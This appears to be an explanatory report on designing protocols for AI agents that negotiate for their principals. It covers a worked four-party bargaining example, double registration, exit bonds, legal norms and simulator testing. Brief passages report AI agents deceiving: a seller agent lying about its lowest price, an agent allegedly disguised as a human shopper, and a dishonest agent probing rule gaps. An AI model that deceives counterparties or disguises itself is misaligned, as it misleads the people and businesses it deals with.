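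In the experiment closest to treaty talks, three agents had to divide five tasks, each knowing only its own costs, and agree on exactly the same division within six rounds. They agreed in one of 24 trials, on a division only about half as efficient as the best of the 243 possible. Albayaydh and Zhao then used up their daily allowance of model calls, so they never ran the task with the checker. They also found that their supposedly free conversations had required a strict message format. The poor result may therefore have more to do with the format, the deadline and the use of a small model than with group bargaining in general. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest letting a majority accept a division, which would make agreement easier but take away each agent's veto.

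### A worked protocol for four agents

Suppose four shops want to share a delivery service that would save them 1,000 euros a week in total. Their agents have to agree on how to divide the savings. Without the shared service, a supermarket could save 400 euros by other means, two grocers 80 each, and a bakery 40. These fallbacks add up to 600, so the surplus is 400, and the Nash benchmark gives each shop its fallback plus 100. The service needs all four shops. A protocol could work like this:

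1. Each principal proves its identity and tells the platform the least it would accept. The platform keeps this limit secret and draws the order of turns by lot.
2. The agents enter their needs and objections in a form. A neutral drafter writes a contract from them and revises it after every failed vote.
3. The agent whose turn it is proposes how to divide the savings and puts the contract to a vote. If the vote fails, the turn passes to the next agent in the order.
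4. Agents may meet in a private caucus. Any text they agree on there must reach all four at least ten minutes before a vote.
5. The contract passes if all four vote yes and it gives every principal at least its limit.
6. After each failed vote, there is a 10% chance that the platform ends the talks for good.

The last step is to end the talks at a random point, as suggested earlier for talks between two agents. If the talks always stopped after four votes, the agent with the last turn could keep all 400 euros of surplus.

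If all four agents are rational and know one another's fallbacks, the first proposer gains 116 euros over its fallback. The next agent in line could refuse and would then have a 90% chance of becoming the proposer, so the first proposer must offer it 90% of that gain, or about 105. By the same reasoning, the third agent needs 94 and the fourth 85, and the four gains add up to 400. Because the order is random, each shop can expect 100 before the draw, which is its Nash share.

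Real agents refuse more often than rational ones, so ending the talks at random will destroy some good deals. If the first four votes fail, there is a 34% chance that the talks will have ended by then. The calculation also does not account for differences in skill. A stronger agent might persuade the bakery's agent to accept 45 euros, which the fallback check would allow.

Each part of the protocol depends on information that the platform has to obtain somehow.

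| Part | What the software must know | What it must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback check | Each principal's limit and what the contract is worth to that principal | No agent can accept less than its limit |
| Drafter | Every party's needs and objections | No vote takes place while an objection is unread |
| Rotating proposer | A random order that no party can influence | Only the agent whose turn it is can call a vote |
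| Caucus channel | Who belongs to the bloc | Outsiders can't read it, and its texts reach everyone before a vote |
| Decision rule | Which agents act for different principals | Only an explicit yes counts, so silence blocks a deal |

The fallback check needs the most information. Comparing two sums of money is easy, but the bakery's owner may also care about getting flour before 5 a.m., and would have to tell the platform what a late delivery costs, say 30 euros. The contract should also bind the parties only to terms entered in fields the software can check, because a harmful clause in free text could go undetected.

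The platform should use the secret limits only to block bad acceptances. If it used them to calculate a fair division, parties would have a reason to lie about them. For example, the supermarket could claim a fallback of 480 instead of 400. The apparent surplus would shrink to 320, and the supermarket's Nash share would rise from 500 to 560 euros.

### One company with two seats

The decision rule depends on the four agents acting for four different principals. Suppose the supermarket registers a second agent in the name of a shell company that has no fallback. Five parties then share the surplus of 400 euros, so each can expect 80. The supermarket collects two shares, or 160 euros instead of 100, while each of the other shops gets 20 euros less. The supermarket can do this even though every shop has a veto. Under majority voting, it would also have an extra vote.

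A signed Agent Card can show which organization issued it but not whether two organizations have the same owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording agents' past behavior, and warns that this requires persistent identities because an agent can otherwise return under a new name. A platform could check companies against ownership registers and people against bank accounts or government identification, but this would shut out some people who lack the right documents. A refundable deposit for each seat is simpler, but it deters cheats only if the platform keeps the money when it catches them.

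### Who runs the platform, and who pays?

Whoever runs the platform can see every principal's limit, so the supermarket shouldn't run it. If the operator charges a fee for each completed deal, it has a reason to hurry weak agents into signing. A flat fee avoids this but is hard on small trades, since a $20 fee would exceed the median price in Anthropic's office market. International organizations often charge members according to their ability to pay, but the largest contributors can then threaten to withhold the money.

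The rules should be public. Albayaydh and Zhao argue for developing them openly, because a private checker would give its owner an information advantage. They acknowledge that a dishonest agent could also use a checker to look for gaps in the rules. They didn't measure the checker's running time or cost, though a simple check of message formats should need little computation compared with running the models.

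### Strong parties can go elsewhere

The supermarket may not want to use the platform. It can expect 500 euros a week there, but if it could get 550 by approaching the other shops one at a time, it would prefer that. The other shops can prevent this only by refusing to negotiate outside the platform. The United States and Europe exploited the same weakness when they left the old GATT.

Businesses can also refuse to deal with a customer's agent. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) gives the example of a car dealer, who decides which prices to disclose, through which channels, and on what conditions. The article is an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers and would profit if businesses had to deal with agents. But the conflict is real. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser could shop on Amazon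 for its users, and accused it of disguising its agent as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the person it works for.

A business is generally free to choose its customers, with exceptions such as laws against discrimination and limits on dominant firms. Even a legal duty to answer agents would be easy to evade, because a dealer could quote agents the list price and offer discounts only to people who visit in person. A regulator could check for this by sending matched requests, half from agents and half from people. Governments could also require fair negotiation rules in their own purchasing, where suppliers have a strong reason to stay.

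### Agreements that one side can leave

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models parties that repeatedly make and break binding agreements. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to it. The paper compares letting any member end the agreement alone, as most treaties and commercial contracts do, with requiring everyone's consent.

Heitzig proves that under either rule, the parties keep any agreement they reach that includes all of them. Roughly, a party that would later want to leave could have foreseen this and would not have signed. The proof assumes that nothing changes after the signing, and it doesn't cover a party that stays in but fails to do its share, such as a supermarket that always has its own pallets loaded first.

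The parties are less certain to reach a full agreement. Fast negotiation can make this harder because an agent can keep demanding better terms at almost no cost. A week's delay costs the four shops 400 euros of surplus, but a ten-second delay costs them less than a cent. The 10% risk in the worked protocol makes each refusal expensive again. Heitzig leaves open whether parties that bargain very fast could go on making and breaking partial deals forever. An earlier four-party example of such a cycle no longer holds under the paper's revised definitions.

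Heitzig recommends that software agents make it hard to leave without the others' consent. They can place money in escrow, where a third party holds it until they meet the agreed conditions, post a bond that they lose on leaving, or let a shared program carry out the contract. Suppose the delivery contract lasts 50 weeks, and after ten weeks another carrier offers the supermarket 530 euros a week instead of 500. Leaving would gain the supermarket 30 × 40 = 1,200 euros, so a bond of 1,500 would keep it in the contract. The bakery may not have 1,500 euros to spare, but it has fewer tempting alternatives. The platform could therefore base each party's bond on what that party might gain by leaving.

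Escrow is less reliable against a very powerful party. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make credible promises not to misuse powerful AI. If the government gets its deposit back on a fixed schedule, it can break its promise once it has recovered all the money. It might also be strong enough to seize the deposit, or gain so much from breaking its promise that losing a politically realistic deposit would make little difference. A supermarket can't seize money held in escrow, but it could also leave once it had its bond back, so the platform should return the bond only when the agreement ends.

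Strict exit rules can also trap the weaker party. Heitzig warns that the model leaves out mistakes, private information and changing circumstances, which are the main reasons to want to leave an agreement. If the bakery's agent accepts 45 euros a week by mistake, the bakery would need the supermarket's consent to get out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators for expensive deals, although both work only at human speed. A platform could give smaller parties a few days to cancel freely before the bonds take effect. If the supermarket had the same right, it could use the signed contract to seek a better offer elsewhere.

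*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that agents may have more reason to deceive one another when they can't make credible commitments. It develops contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves.

### Who is setting the norms?

Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a reasonable outcome, according to an October 2026 Financial Times report summarized in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). The company is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网科技 adds that Anthropic's work covers "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

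Lawyers' norms would not stop an agent from bluffing about its limit. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the official commentary, statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. By that standard, the AI seller that lied about its lowest price for a loaf of bread did nothing unusual. Lawyers can rely on the other side to expect such bluffs, but a weak AI agent may believe them.

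Colliander notes that Anthropic's report on its book market also draws on rules for financial professions. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A certificate that showed how well an agent negotiates would help buyers, since general benchmarks predict this poorly. But if certification is expensive, it could raise the price of the cheap agents that poorer people use.

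A norm against ruthlessness would barely reduce what users gain from bargaining. Half of the agents in the book market had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus raised the score by six times as much. In Michelle Vaccaro's much larger set of simulated negotiations, warm agents even did better than cold ones. But such a norm probably wouldn't protect weaker parties much, because most of the advantage comes from the model, and a polite agent can have a better model too. A norm that Anthropic adopts for Claude also doesn't bind agents from other companies.

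### What existing law covers

Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies when software does the bargaining. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a trade-press article on Project Deal, therefore goes too far when it says in its title that the legal frameworks don't exist. In the European Union, for example, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. Buyers could use this right to undo many bad deals if they noticed them in time, but Project Deal's participants mostly didn't notice.

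Automated haggling might also weaken consumers' protection against unfair contract terms. Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair terms in a consumer contract don't bind the consumer, but only if the parties did not negotiate them individually. If a shopper's agent has argued over the refund clause, the seller could claim that the shopper negotiated it and is bound by it. It isn't clear that courts would agree. The directive also generally doesn't allow courts to review whether a clearly stated price is fair, so it wouldn't help someone who simply paid too much.

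Consumer law mostly doesn't cover private individuals trading with each other, as in Project Deal, or small firms dealing with large ones. A narrower 2019 EU law protects farmers and food suppliers from buyers in a higher turnover band. It bans certain practices outright, such as paying for perishable food more than 30 days late or canceling an order at short notice. Rules like these suit a negotiation protocol because software can compare two companies' turnover and reject a late payment date without judging whether the whole bargain is fair.

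### Testing a protocol before use

The software itself is the easiest part to test. Developers can run it with simple scripted agents that vote out of turn, accept losses, invent extra parties or stop responding, and check that no invalid contract gets through. To learn whether the protocol protects weaker parties, they would have to pair strong models with weak ones, swap their roles, and compare the results with those from free conversation. The tests should record both the weaker side's absolute gain and its share, because a rule can raise the share while causing more deals to fail.

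The scoring program needs testing too. In an early run of Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining task, it detected deals in only 70% of the smaller model's free conversations. The message types would therefore have appeared to raise the deal rate by 30 points, when the real increase was about three. Thirty trials are also too few to detect such small effects. Reliably distinguishing a 90% deal rate from a 97% one takes about 200 negotiations under each set of rules.

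Simulated negotiators can mislead in a less obvious way. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had AI agents playing a regulator and four interest groups bargain over limits on bank trading or emergency power cuts. After 15 turns, the regulator would decide anything still unresolved. Without structured notes on the talks, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't help; the agents reached no agreements in 135 runs.

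The failures could look like real negotiation. In the power-cut scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning used a wide variety of moves, softened its positions in 93% of runs, and never took the same path twice, but all 15 runs ended without agreement. A tester who read a few transcripts would probably have thought the simulation was working.

Agreement was possible under the same rules. When each agent kept short private notes on concessions, opponents and open issues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs and DeepSeek in 41. Ready-made notes had no effect, so agents benefited only from notes they wrote themselves. Scripted agents that followed textbook concession strategies also agreed in most runs.

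Andric recommends rejecting a simulator whose talks nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, because no known human setting works like that. In the American rule-making talks that inspired the experiment, the parties reach full consensus about a third of the time. By this test, even the agents with notes agreed too often to stand in for people.

Agents used to test a protocol for AI agents don't have to behave like people, since the protocol's users will be models too, but they do have to match the agents that will use it. If a developer compares majority voting with unanimity using agents that keep no notes, nearly every negotiation could fail under both rules, leading the developer to conclude wrongly that the voting rule makes no difference. Test agents therefore need the same memory, tools and instructions as the agents that principals will send, and the developer should repeat the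 tests whenever a widely used model changes.

Simulations leave out people who give their agents poor instructions, strong parties who choose another platform, and companies that register twice. A small live market with real goods, low spending limits and a right to cancel would reveal some of these problems cheaply. Project Deal came close to this. It assigned models at random, and a platform that did the same could measure whether new rules narrow the gap between people with stronger and weaker agents.
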